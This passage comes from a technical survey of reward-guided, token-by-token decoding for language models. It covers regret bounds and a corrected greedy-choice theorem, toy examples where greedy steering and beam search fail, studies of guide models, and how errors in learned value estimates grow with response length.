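In the other version, the prompt is always the same but the reward can be any function of the response. Each response is then like a separate slot machine, and seeing its payouts gives no information about the others. With $n$ possible tokens, the regret is at least of order $\min(\sqrt{n^H T},\, T)$. With only ten tokens and ten positions, the regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds until about round ten billion.

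### Diminishing distance with more commons

As in the greedy guarantee for sequences, let $f$ give a score to every string, finished or not. Shin and colleagues call their condition "diminishing distance with more commons", or DDMC. For any two strings $y$ and $z$ of the same length and any token $a$, it requires

$$|f(ya) - f(za)| \le |f(y) - f(z)|.$$

Their reasoning is that two texts with more words in common at the end should give the user more similar experiences.

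Diminishing returns compares a prefix with a longer version of itself, while DDMC compares two different strings of equal length. Neither condition implies the other. In the earlier summary example, sentences 1 and 2 each cover six facts, with no overlap. If one summary starts with sentence 1 and the other with sentence 2, adding sentence 1 to both gives totals of 6 and 12, because the first summary now repeats itself. The gap grows from 0 to 6, so this coverage score has diminishing returns but violates DDMC.

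For an example of the opposite, suppose each token has a fixed value, and the score is the sum of each token's value times its position. A shared token adds the same amount to both strings' scores, so the gap between them stays the same and DDMC holds. But a token is worth more later than earlier, so returns increase. Greedy choice is exactly optimal here, because the choice at one position doesn't affect what tokens are worth at other positions.

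### The proof for greedy choice

The theorem also assumes a limit on how much one token choice can immediately change the score. Let $o$ be the best response. If another string first differs from $o$ at position $i$, the two scores after $i$ tokens can differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Shin and colleagues call this the single-level deviation. They expect it to be small because one token rarely changes a text much, especially if the system considers only the model's most probable tokens.

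Let $g$ be the greedy response. Shin and colleagues pad both responses to length $H$ with end-of-sequence tokens, which they assume don't change the score. The gap after $h$ tokens is

$$D_h = f(o_{1:h}) - f(g_{1:h}).$$

The proof compares both strings with a hybrid, $g_{1:h-1}o_h$, which adds the best response's next token to the greedy prefix:

$$D_h = \big[f(o_{1:h}) - f(g_{1:h-1}o_h)\big] + \big[f(g_{1:h-1}o_h) - f(g_{1:h})\big].$$

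The strings in the first bracket end with the same token, $o_h$. By DDMC, their difference is at most $|D_{h-1}|$. The second bracket is at most zero, because greedy choice considered $o_h$ at that point and picked a token that scored at least as well. Therefore

$$D_h \le |D_{h-1}|.$$

Shin and colleagues apply this inequality repeatedly, back to the first position $i$ where the responses differ. The gap there is at most $\varepsilon$, so they conclude that $D_H \le \varepsilon$.

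### When the greedy prefix is ahead

The repeated step works only if the gap never becomes negative. The inequality limits how far the greedy prefix can fall behind, but its right-hand side is an absolute value, which is also large when the greedy prefix is far ahead. A later token can then turn that lead into an equally large deficit. The longer proof of Shin and colleagues' first regret bound states the assumption that the gap is never negative, but the proof of the greedy theorem doesn't.

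A small example shows that the stated bound is wrong. Suppose every response has five tokens, each either A or B. An unfinished prefix scores 0.1 for every A. A finished response scores 1 minus 0.1 for every A. Both conditions hold with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, since the gap in score between two strings is always 0.1 times the difference in their numbers of As. Greedy choice produces AAAAB, which scores 0.6, while BBBBB scores 1. The loss is 0.4, four times the stated limit.

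To correct the bound, we also need to limit how far ahead the greedy prefix can get. Compare both prefixes with $o_{1:h-1}g_h$, which adds the greedy token to the best response's prefix. It differs from $o_{1:h}$ by at most one token, so their scores are within $\varepsilon$. It shares its last token with $g_{1:h}$, so by DDMC their scores are within $|D_{h-1}|$. This gives

$$|D_h| \le |D_{h-1}| + \varepsilon.$$

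After $H-1$ tokens the absolute gap is at most $(H-1)\varepsilon$, so the original inequality gives $D_H \le (H-1)\varepsilon$ for responses of at least two tokens. The example reaches this bound. Letting responses stop early doesn't restore the original bound, since a similar example with three tokens, including the end marker, loses $2\varepsilon$.

Both bounds are additive, although Shin and colleagues state theirs as an approximation ratio of $1 - \varepsilon$. The two forms agree only when the best reward is 1. If the best reward is 0.1, an additive loss of 0.05 is half of that reward.

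Greedy choice would be exactly optimal, however much the gaps grew, if adding the same token never reversed the order of two equally long prefixes. If the greedy prefix was ahead, it would stay ahead after adding $o_h$ to both prefixes, and the actual greedy token would score at least as well as $o_h$. DDMC doesn't rule out such reversals, and in the example the last token causes one.

### How much the assumptions rule out

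The last inequality didn't use the fact that $g$ was greedy, so it holds for any string, and the extra $\varepsilon$ is needed only where the string's token differs from the best response's. A response that differs from the best one in $k$ positions therefore scores within $k\varepsilon$ of it, and every possible response scores within $H\varepsilon$. The guarantee for greedy choice, a loss of at most $(H-1)\varepsilon$, is only one $\varepsilon$ better than the guarantee for arbitrary text. In the example, only AAAAA scores lower than the greedy response.

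DDMC is restrictive even without a limit on $\varepsilon$. If two equally long prefixes have the same score, their gap is zero and must stay zero under every shared continuation. So a prefix's score and length must together contain everything about it that could affect later scores.

Suppose a user asks how long a marathon is. "About 26" and "About 42" are equally good beginnings, because a marathon is about 26 miles or 42 kilometres. Adding "miles" makes the first answer right and the second wrong, while adding "kilometres" does the reverse. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, DDMC can hold only if the two beginnings already differ by a full point, which makes $\varepsilon$ at least 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

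DDMC is also incompatible with the usual convention that unfinished text has no reward. If all unfinished prefixes score zero, adding the end-of-sequence token to any two prefixes of the same length must give the same reward. All complete responses of one length then have the same reward, and the system can only choose the length. Using prefix values as scores doesn't solve this in general. In the two-token toy example, the average values of A and B differ by 0.1, but after a shared A the gap is 0.4. The best-case and exponential values also violate DDMC in this example, although greedy steering by either one finds the best response.

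Shin and colleagues argue that the single-token limit isn't very restrictive, because scores could still diverge later. DDMC prevents this when the later text is the same. Together, the two assumptions mean that changing one token of the best response while keeping the rest changes the reward by at most $\varepsilon$.

By contrast, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) hypothesizes that replacing one token with a probable alternative can significantly change the outcome of the following text. For example, when a model is asked about the current British head of state, its answer can depend on whether it writes that the year is 2021 or 2024. This doesn't directly contradict DDMC, because the later text also differs, but it shows why a difference that looks minor when the model writes it may need a large score gap. The paper also predicts that most of the tokens a model is likely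 to choose affect only the surface of the text.

Shin and colleagues also apply their theorem to the model's own probabilities, with $f(y)$ as the probability of the string $y$. They suggest that this helps explain why greedy decoding works so well in practice. But probabilities often violate DDMC. In the earlier low-temperature example, greedy decoding starts with A, which has probability 0.6, and ends with a response of probability 0.06, while B leads to a single response of probability 0.4. The gap between the prefixes A and B is 0.2, but adding the same token to both widens it to at least 0.34 if that token completes the B response.

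*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a general construction of this kind. For any probability up to one half, it builds a model whose most probable response has that probability, and adds a "trap token" that diverts greedy decoding at the first step. If the response's probability is above one half, greedy decoding always finds it, because each of its tokens must have a conditional probability above one half. Long responses rarely have such high probabilities, and an additive error bound guarantees little when the best response has a tiny probability.

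### The learning algorithms

For the linear problem, Shin and colleagues propose an algorithm called EOFUL. It keeps a set of plausible values for $\theta$ and, at each position, picks the token that scores best under the most favourable of them. After each response, it uses the reward to update the set. Its regret is at most of order

$$cH\sqrt{dT\log T},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the embedding. The constant $c$ comes from another assumption, which limits how large a prefix's embedding can be compared with that of the complete response, as measured by a matrix built from past responses. In their simulation this ratio stayed below 1.25.

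When the prompt is repeated, the GreedyETC algorithm builds a response one token at a time. At each position, it tries every possible next token repeatedly, ending the response there each time, and keeps the token with the highest average reward. This needs DDMC to hold only for responses that stop at the point of comparison, so unfinished text doesn't need separate scores. But DDMC still requires that two stopped responses with equal rewards have equal rewards after any shared continuation. Mathematics problems might violate this, since two half-finished solutions could both receive no reward if they stopped there, even though the same next lines would complete only one of them.

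GreedyETC's regret bound is of order $nH\,T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$. The abstract by Shin and colleagues gives $\sqrt{T^{2/3}}$, which equals $T^{1/3}$, but the theorem and its proof give $T^{2/3}$.

These bounds become informative only after a very large number of rounds. With 4,096-dimensional embeddings and 30-token responses, the EOFUL bound, ignoring constant factors, exceeds the worst possible regret until tens of millions of rounds have passed. Even if GreedyETC considers only 15 tokens per position, its trials would use up every round unless $T$ is above about two billion.

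Both bounds have a more basic problem. They require $\varepsilon$ to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and any response loses at most $H\varepsilon$. A system that learned nothing and wrote arbitrary text in every round would therefore still have a total regret of order $H\sqrt{T}$, which is no worse than either bound.

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later method, adapts a model to a new user by generating two responses at a time and learning a reward function from which one the user prefers. The paper cites Shin and colleagues' regret bound as support for choosing tokens one by one if DDMC holds, but doesn't test whether it does. With GPT-4o simulating the user, the reward levelled off after 40 to 60 interactions. This is evidence that the method works, but the regret bound can't explain such fast learning.

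### Looking several tokens ahead

Shin and colleagues also propose a weaker condition, under which the gap between two strings must not be larger after the same $k$ tokens have been added to both, though it can widen before all $k$ have been added. The algorithm then chooses the best block of $k$ tokens at each step instead of the best single token. The proof needs the condition only at the boundaries between blocks, so a score that depends on a number and its unit together is not a problem if both fall in the same block.

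Choosing tokens in blocks takes more evaluations because there are $n^k$ possible blocks. With 15 candidate tokens, choosing three tokens separately takes 45 evaluations, and choosing them as a block takes 3,375. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible blocks of just two tokens. Shin and colleagues only outline the proof, which uses the same step from a signed gap to an absolute one.

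### Tests with Llama 3

Shin and colleagues checked DDMC on real text from two standard datasets: TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, and HH-RLHF, which contains responses rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. They joined each question to its answers, cut pairs of these texts to the same length, and grouped the pairs by how many tokens the two texts shared at the end. They computed each text's embedding by averaging the last-layer vectors of Llama3-8B-Instruct over all tokens.

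The average distance between embeddings fell as the number of shared final tokens rose. This held for Euclidean distance and for the difference in scores with every coordinate of $\theta$ set to 1. Two more datasets and three other distance measures showed the same tendency. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they verified the condition only on average, whereas the theorem needs it for every pair of strings. The tests also compare different pairs at each number of shared tokens, rather than following one pair as it receives more.

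They also don't measure rewards that people gave. A linear reward can differ between two texts by at most the distance between their embeddings times the length of $\theta$. The actual difference can grow even when this limit falls. Two texts about marathons could have very similar embeddings even though one gives the wrong unit.

Averaging alone could produce much of the pattern. If each token's vector were independent of the surrounding text, adding the same token to two strings of $h$ tokens would multiply the distance between their averages by $h/(h+1)$. Going from 10 to 11 tokens would reduce the distance by 9%, whatever the token meant. In a real model the vectors depend on context, so this calculation is only approximate.

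Longer texts can also have more similar embeddings even when the added tokens differ. This matters because pairs that share many final tokens must be longer. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths and averaged the token vectors from the DeBERTa model. The average cosine similarity between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, so the average squared distance between the normalized embeddings fell by two-thirds. A model trained to compare sentences showed almost no such trend, so the size of the effect in Llama 3 is unknown.

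In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging each vector in a set with randomly chosen others reduces the expected distance between them. For a set of $n$ vectors, the dot-product distance in their theorem shrinks by at most $1/n$ of its original value. Their experiments suggest that changes of topic within a text matter more than its length.

Shin and colleagues also tested EOFUL in a simulation with an artificial reward, 30-token responses and the 15 most probable tokens at each step. Its regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, though in some runs it learned slowly. The sample responses are more useful for judging greedy choice, because they include greedy responses chosen using the true reward function. For one prompt, the greedy response scored 22.87 and EOFUL's scored 28.34. For another, the greedy response scored −2.99, while a string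 of garbled characters from a system using the wrong $\theta$ scored 56.36. Shin and colleagues note that greedy decoding "is not necessarily optimal for some circumstances".

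## How greedy steering fails with exact values

Greedy steering can earn far less reward than the best response even when every prefix value is exact. With exact average values, its response always earns at least the base model's mean reward, but that mean can be a tiny fraction of the best possible reward. Keeping several prefixes at once doesn't necessarily help.

### What exact average values guarantee

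Because the average value of a prefix is a weighted mean of the values one token later, at least one next token must have a value no lower than the prefix's own. Greedy steering picks the token with the highest value, so the value never falls along the way. It starts at the base model's expected reward and ends at the reward of the finished response, which gives

$$r(x, y_{\text{greedy}}) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x, y)].$$

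Reinforcement-learning researchers call this policy improvement.

If the reward can take only two values, this floor makes greedy steering optimal. Suppose a correct answer has reward 1 and a wrong one has reward 0. If the base model has any chance of being correct, its mean reward is above zero. The greedy response's reward is at least that mean, so it must be 1. With exact average values, greedy steering would therefore solve every mathematics problem that the base model solves even one time in a billion. Failure requires at least three reward levels, such as the toy example's 0, 0.6 and 1.

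The guarantee also requires the method to score every possible next token. If it scores only the base model's most probable candidates, all of them may have values below the mean.

The floor also fails to hold for scores that add the base model's log-probability to the value, as many decoders do. Suppose A has probability 0.9 and leads to a reward of 0, while B has probability 0.1 and leads to a reward of 1. At $\beta = 1$, the combined scores are −0.11 for A and −1.30 for B. Always taking the top score produces A and a reward of 0, which is below the base model's average of 0.1.

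### A few excellent endings against many poor ones

Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which greedy steering does only slightly better than the floor. The base model writes $H$ random bits. With $H = 20$, the rewards and values are as follows.

| First bit | Reward | Average value | Best-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 if the last ten bits are all 0, otherwise 0 | 1/1024 | 1 |
| 1 | Always 1/512 | 1/512 | 1/512 |

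Greedy steering starts with 1 because its average value is twice as high. Every response that starts this way earns 1/512, about 0.2% of the maximum. The base model's mean reward is 3/2048, so greedy steering improves on it by only a third.

Sampling with the same values does much better. The target is the reward-weighted distribution, in which a response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$. For this target, the average value is the exact weight for each token, as in FUDGE. Sampling starts with 0 one time in three. It then always reaches a reward of 1, because the value drops to zero as soon as one of the last ten bits is 1, and sampling never picks a token with zero weight. The expected reward is about 0.335, or 171 times the reward from greedy steering. Drawing ten samples and keeping the best gives a 98% chance of getting the full reward, whereas repeating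 greedy steering gives the same poor result every time.

The gap between greedy steering and sampling widens with length. For 40 bits, greedy steering scores 1/524,288, while sampling scores about a third of the maximum. Greedy steering fails for the same reason in Zhou and colleagues' left-or-right example, but there it scores a tenth of the maximum. The new example shows that greedy steering isn't guaranteed any fixed fraction of the maximum.

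Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that sampling isn't always better than greedy steering. If a response is only one token long, greedy steering always picks the best response, while sampling sometimes picks another.

In the 20-bit example, the whole loss comes from the first bit. If greedy steering had to start with 0, it would write zeros in the last ten positions and earn the full reward. The average value of the prefix 0 doesn't reflect this because it is calculated with the unsteered base model finishing the response. A developer could recompute the values with the steered model finishing each response instead. The prefix 0 would then have a value of 1, and a second round of greedy steering would find a best response. But harder problems can need many rounds, each with a new set of values.

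### Why a wider search still fails

Beam search is a common remedy for short-sighted choices. It keeps the $W$ highest-scoring prefixes, extends each with every possible token, and again keeps the best $W$. Greedy steering is the case $W = 1$.

In the 20-bit example, beam search fails at every width up to 512. For the first ten bits, each prefix that starts with 1 is worth 1/512, and each prefix that starts with 0 is worth half as much. There are 512 ten-bit prefixes that start with 1, enough to fill the beam. Narrower beams lose the better start, 0, sooner, and a beam of width 16 has no prefixes that start with 0 after the fifth bit. The surviving prefixes differ only in bits that don't affect the reward, so the extra width adds no useful variety.

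At a width of 513, one prefix that starts with 0 survives the tenth bit. Adding another 0 doubles its value to 1/512, which ties it with the prefixes that start with 1, so whether it survives depends on how the program breaks ties. A width of 1,025 always works. The width required for beam search to succeed doubles with every two bits added to the response, so it soon becomes impractical.

With exact best-case values, a width of 1 is enough, because a first bit of 0 has a value of 1 and a first bit of 1 has a value of 1/512. Rashid and colleagues' FaRMA aims for the best-case value, but sampling would rarely find it here, because only one in 1,024 completions that start with 0 earns any reward.

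### The regularized version

The exponential value gives more weight to rare high rewards, but greedy steering can still fail with it. In Rohatgi and colleagues' second example, the rewards are the same as in the first, except that responses starting with 1 earn 1/2. They set $\beta = 1/((H-2)\log 2)$, which is about 0.080 for 20 bits. The exponential value is about 257 for a first bit of 0 and 512 for a first bit of 1, so greedy steering picks 1 and earns 1/2.

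Greedy steering starts with 1 and gets a reward of 1/2. Exact sampling from the tilted distribution starts with 0 a third of the time and then nearly always gets a reward of 1, so its expected reward is about 2/3. Beam search again fails at widths up to 512, but this time a width of 513 is enough, because the surviving prefix's value rises to about 513 at the next bit, above the others.

The next table varies $\beta$ while keeping the rewards and the length fixed. It shows the exponential values as $\beta \log V_{\exp}$, which puts them on the same scale as the rewards.

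| $\beta$ | Value of starting with 0 | Value of starting with 1 | Greedy reward | Expected reward when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.080 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.98 |

Greedy steering switches to the better start once $\beta$ falls below about 0.072, and at this length it then earns more reward than sampling. Rohatgi and colleagues note that as $\beta$ goes to zero, the exponential value on the reward scale approaches the best-case value, so greedy steering and beam search both succeed in that limit. But the switching point shrinks roughly as $1/H$, so for 200 bits $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.0072.

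A general bound follows from the argument behind the floor. The exponential value is also an average over next tokens, so it never falls under greedy steering. Let $r_{\max}$ be the highest possible reward, and let $p$ be the base model's total probability of the responses that earn it. Then

$$r(x, y_{\text{greedy}}) \;\ge\; \beta \log Z(x) \;\ge\; r_{\max} - \beta \log \frac{1}{p}.$$

The middle term is the highest regularized objective that any distribution can reach. In the second example at $\beta = 0.080$, it is 0.477, just below the 0.5 that greedy steering achieves. The last term shows that the shortfall from the best reward vanishes as $\beta$ goes to zero. But $p$ often shrinks exponentially with response length, so $\log(1/p)$ grows in proportion to the length and $\beta$ has to shrink to compensate. A small $\beta$ also makes the values harder to estimate.

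The floor applies to the reward, not to the regularized objective. At $\beta = 0.080$, the base model generates the greedy response with probability $2^{-20}$, so always producing it incurs a penalty of 1.11. The regularized objective is therefore −0.61, compared with 0.25 for the base model.

### Greedy choice by the model's own probabilities

Ordinary greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, can also be short-sighted. If the goal is the most probable response, the scores are exact because the model's own probabilities define the goal. *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "greedy adversarial", from 2020 work by Meister and colleagues, for a model whose most probable response requires a token other than the most probable one at some step. For such a model, greedy decoding may produce a response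 whose probability is arbitrarily far below the maximum.

They illustrate this with an imaginary model, trained before Joe Biden became US president, that has to give the shortest name of a president. Greedy decoding produces "James" because "Ja" is the most probable first token. Beam search finds "John", the most probable complete answer. The correct answer after Biden's inauguration is "Joe", which neither method finds because the model gives it a low probability, an error that better search can't fix.

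The trap-token construction in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the best response has probability 0.4 and starts with the token $a$, after which every further token is certain. The trap token $z$ has probability 0.5, and each of the nine tokens after it has four equally likely options. Greedy decoding picks $z$ because, as in the 20-bit example, its many weak endings together outweigh the one strong ending. The resulting response has a probability of about two in a million.

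The construction requires the best response to have a probability strictly below one half. At exactly one half, greedy decoding can go wrong only if two tokens tie. The theorem shows only that greedy decoding fails for some models with low confidence in their best response, so the paper also goes too far in concluding that it fails for all of them. For example, if a model gives the best token a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, whatever came before, greedy decoding finds the most probable response, even though that response has a probability of only about 0.00003.

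Real models show this short-sightedness. *Reflection-Window Decoding* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with beam search on questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, and measured how often the greedy text was at least as probable as the beam search text. Greedy decoding consistently fell short, even over a few new tokens and when it continued a partly written response. Beam search doesn't always find the most probable text either, so greedy decoding misses it at least as often as this comparison suggests.

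Tang and colleagues also prove that when the greedy text first becomes less probable than the best text, the model can't be certain of its next token. In the trap example, the model's top choice after $z$ has a probability of only 0.25. This uncertainty appears after the mistake, and it doesn't prove that a mistake was made, because a model can also be uncertain when several continuations are equally good.

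They turned this into a method that rewrites the last four tokens with beam search whenever the model was uncertain about all four. With GPT-4o as the judge, the method had a 67% win rate against greedy decoding on MT-Bench, compared with 46% for beam search throughout. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Phi-3-Medium's accuracy was 78.15% with the new method, 78.14% with greedy decoding and 76.44% with beam search. Beam search usually finds more probable text, so these results suggest that a more probable response isn't always better.

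*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* gives a theoretical reason by treating decoding as a decision problem. It shows that choosing the most probable response is optimal only if every other response counts as equally wrong. Most writing tasks don't fit this condition, because many responses are nearly as good as the best one.

Other evidence suggests that greedy decoding's short-sightedness may matter little on some tasks. Josifoski and colleagues found no significant difference between types of decoding algorithm when the model's training matched the test data and the goal. In a much smaller test, *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Harada et al., 2025) found that each model assigned a higher probability to its greedy answer to a puzzle than to the reference solution. But the test compared the greedy answer with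 only one alternative, so it can't show that the greedy answer was the most probable.

### When guidance makes a model worse

Two studies from 2026 report that steering token by token can make a model perform worse than it does without steering. Both studies guide the model with a second language model instead of a reward or value function.

In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) first tested an existing method in which a small aligned model chooses the next token whenever the larger base model is unsure. They ran it on six benchmarks with pairs drawn from nine models. The results depended heavily on the guide. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model solved 11% of grade-school mathematics problems alone, 27% with a Qwen guide and 59% with a Gemma guide. Other combinations did worse than the unguided model, and Qwen models guiding other Qwen models failed on all six benchmarks.

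Pairs with more frequent interventions tended to score lower, and this correlation was significant on three benchmarks. Gan and colleagues attribute it to unreliable guidance. The guide often performs poorly at the same points as the base model, and a bad token creates more uncertainty, which triggers more interventions. The correlation can't establish this explanation, since difficult questions could cause both the uncertainty and the low scores. Too many interventions can't be the whole explanation either, because limiting them to 15% of tokens made the mathematics results worse for all four pairs tested, in one case reducing accuracy from 67% to 58%.

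The same researchers then studied specialized models in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026). The method blends the next-token probabilities of a base model and a guide model when the base model is unsure. The base model was Mathstral-7B, which is trained for mathematics, and the guides were general-purpose models. The third column of the table counts responses that contained the correct answer, but not as the final value the grading program read.

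| Guide | Responses that continued past an end marker | Correct answer buried | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11.5% | 79.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 23.7% | 16.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1% | 16.5% | 76.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.4% | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2% | 61.3% | 27.7% |

With the Qwen guide, 84.8% of the responses marked wrong contained the right answer somewhere. Gan and colleagues conclude that the guide made responses continue where the base model would have stopped. But this can't by itself explain the collapse, because responses ran on just as often with the Llama and Gemma guides, which lowered the score by only about three points. The extra text must also have caused the grading program to mark correct answers wrong. The end markers did appear in these responses, so part of the problem may be how the software handled markers from different model families.

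Greedy steering by exact average values couldn't cause such a collapse. With a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, it would answer correctly whenever the base model had any chance of doing so. Once the response contained the right answer, ending it would have the maximum value of 1, so the method would continue only if the final answer was certain to stay correct. The Qwen guide's probabilities reflected how a general-purpose model tends to continue a text and didn't estimate this value, so the collapse is evidence of mismatched guidance rather than short-sighted choices.

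The study also describes a safety failure unrelated to looking ahead. Methods that intervene only when the base model's next-token prediction is uncertain can miss harmful text to which the model assigns high probability. As an alternative, Gan and colleagues adjust the base model's internal activations and let the model select the tokens, including when to stop. This reduced the rate of insecure code from 18% to 14%, and a similar adjustment to the mathematics model left its accuracy essentially unchanged.

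## How value errors grow with length

With exact exponential values, stepwise sampling reproduces the tilted distribution at any length. Learned values contain errors, and the sampler uses a new estimate at every token, so errors that hardly matter in a short response can dominate a long one. How fast the errors build up depends on their size and on whether the estimates for successive prefixes are consistent.

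### A 10% error at every token

Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a base model that generates the tokens A, B and C with equal probability. A response is valid if it contains no C, so when the base model is conditioned on validity, each token is A or B with probability 1/2 each. The exact value of a valid prefix is $(2/3)^{H-h}$, the chance that none of the remaining $H-h$ tokens is C.

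Suppose the value estimate is 10% too high for valid prefixes that end in A and exact for all others. At each step, A then has weight 1.1 and B has weight 1, so the sampler writes A with probability $1.1/2.1 = 0.524$ instead of 0.5. Every response is still valid, but responses contain too many As on average.

The sampler changes a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its number of As, so we can calculate the total variation distance from that number alone. Over $H$ tokens, the average number of As rises from $H/2$ to $H/2 + H/42$, while the standard deviation stays close to $\sqrt{H}/2$. Treating both counts as normally distributed gives

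$$D_{\text{TV}} \approx 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{H}}{42}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At 400 tokens, the averages are 200 and 209.5, the standard deviation is about 10, and the distance is about 0.37. For example, 32.6% of responses should contain at least 205 As, but 69.2% of the sampler's responses do.

| Response length in tokens | Total variation distance from the target |
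|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.37 |
| 1,600 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

The distance grows like the square root of the length until it gets large, because the surplus of As grows in proportion to the length while random variation in their number grows only as the square root of the length. The KL divergence from the target grows linearly, by about 0.0011 per token.

For any value estimate that is always within a factor $\kappa$ of the truth, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance is at most $H\sqrt{2 \log \kappa}$. With 10% errors and 400 tokens this bound is 175, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1. For small errors, we can get a better bound from Hoeffding's lemma, which limits the divergence added by each token to $(\log \kappa)^2/2$. Adding these up and applying Pinsker's inequality gives

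$$D_{\text{TV}} \le \frac{\sqrt{H}}{2} \log \kappa.$$

The bound is now 0.95, and it grows with length at the same rate as the distance in the example. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.05 over 400 tokens, every estimate would have to be within about 0.5% of the exact value.

Rohatgi and colleagues also give a version of the example with a finite $\beta$ and state that its regret is at least proportional to the error times the length. Their proof counts the token that becomes too likely but leaves out the negative terms from the tokens that become less likely. With those terms included, the regret still grows in proportion to the length, but when the error is small, it is proportional to the square of the error.

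The effect also appears when the errors come from training instead of being chosen by hand. Rohatgi and colleagues trained small neural networks to estimate the values in the A, B, C example. Stepwise sampling ended up further from the target than a method that can backtrack, and the gap widened with length.

### A value that is one token late

In another example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model generates random bits, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and $\beta = 1/H$. Under the tilted distribution, each bit is 1 with probability $e/(1+e)$, or about 0.73. The value estimate for each prefix is the exact value of the prefix one token shorter.

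This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, but it gives no guidance. The two candidates for the next bit extend the same shorter prefix, so they get the same score and the sampler writes 1s only half the time. At every length, the expected reward is 0.5 instead of 0.73, and the regularized objective is 0.50 instead of 0.62. At 400 bits, the sampler's outputs contain about 200 ones and samples from the tilted distribution contain about 292, so the two distributions barely overlap. The late score could still reveal a mistake in the previous token, but a sampler that never revises can't use that score.

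Learned values can be similarly late, because a finished sentence or line of code is often easier to judge than an unfinished one. Rohatgi and colleagues reproduce this with a base model that writes bits in blocks of four or five. All the bits in a block are random except the last, which is 1 if the others contain an odd number of 1s. The reward is 1 if every block ends in 0.

The sampler therefore has to choose the second-to-last bit of each block correctly. The value at that point depends on whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, which is known to be hard to learn by gradient descent. One token later, the network only has to check that the block ended in 0. The networks learned the easy positions much sooner than the hard ones. If a network has learned only the easy positions, the sampler guesses the second-to-last bit of each block, so with ten blocks about one attempt in 1,024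 succeeds.

### When errors don't multiply

Errors don't build up if the value estimate $\hat V$ is the exact exponential value for some other reward. Stepwise sampling then draws exactly from the tilted distribution for that reward, so the error depends only on how much that reward differs from the true one on complete responses.

An estimate has this property if its value for each prefix equals the average of its values one token later:

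$$\hat V(x, y_{1:h-1}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_h \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat V(x, y_{1:h})\big].$$

Rohatgi and colleagues call such an estimate consistent. The normalizer at each step is then the previous prefix's estimate, so the intermediate estimates cancel, just as exact values do. A complete response has probability

$$q(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\hat V(x, y)}{\hat V(x)},$$

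where $\hat V(x)$ is the estimate before the first token.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that if a consistent estimate is always within a factor $\kappa$ of the truth, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{2 \log \kappa}$, or 0.44 for 10% errors. Applying Hoeffding's lemma once to the whole response tightens this to $(\log \kappa)/2$, or about 0.05. Neither bound depends on the length of the response.

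The estimate in the A, B, C example isn't consistent. For valid prefixes that end in A, it is about 5% above its own average one token later, and for those that end in B, it is about 5% below. A consistent estimate that favoured A at every step couldn't stay within 10% of the truth, because the advantages would accumulate. For a response of 400 As, it would be more than 100 million times too high.

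### Values from a ratio of two language models

One way to guarantee consistency is to take a second language model $\tilde\pi$, usually a fine-tuned copy of the base model, and define the value of a prefix as the ratio of its probabilities under the two models:

$$\hat V(x, y_{1:h}) = \frac{\tilde\pi(y_{1:h} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:h} \mid x)}.$$

Adding a token $v$ multiplies this ratio by $\tilde p(v)/p(v)$, where $\tilde p$ and $p$ are the next-token probabilities of $\tilde\pi$ and the base model. Averaged over the base model's choices, this factor is

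$$\sum_v p(v)\, \frac{\tilde p(v)}{p(v)} = \sum_v \tilde p(v) = 1,$$

so the average value one token later equals the value of the current prefix. This holds however well or badly $\tilde\pi$ was trained. Researchers call these values implicit, since no network outputs them directly. A common source is direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and treats $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio as the reward.

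An explicit value function is a network that outputs a number for each prefix. Regression usually fits each number to the final reward separately, so the numbers may be inconsistent from one token to the next, even though the exact average rewards they approximate are consistent.

Training can encourage values to be consistent. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) aims for a reward model whose score for every prefix is the expected final reward, which would make the average value consistent. That would help a sampler that uses the score itself as the weight, as FUDGE does. But controlled decoding uses $e^{V_{\text{avg}}/\beta}$ as the weight, which is generally not consistent even when $V_{\text{avg}}$ is exact.

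### Implicit and explicit guidance in experiments

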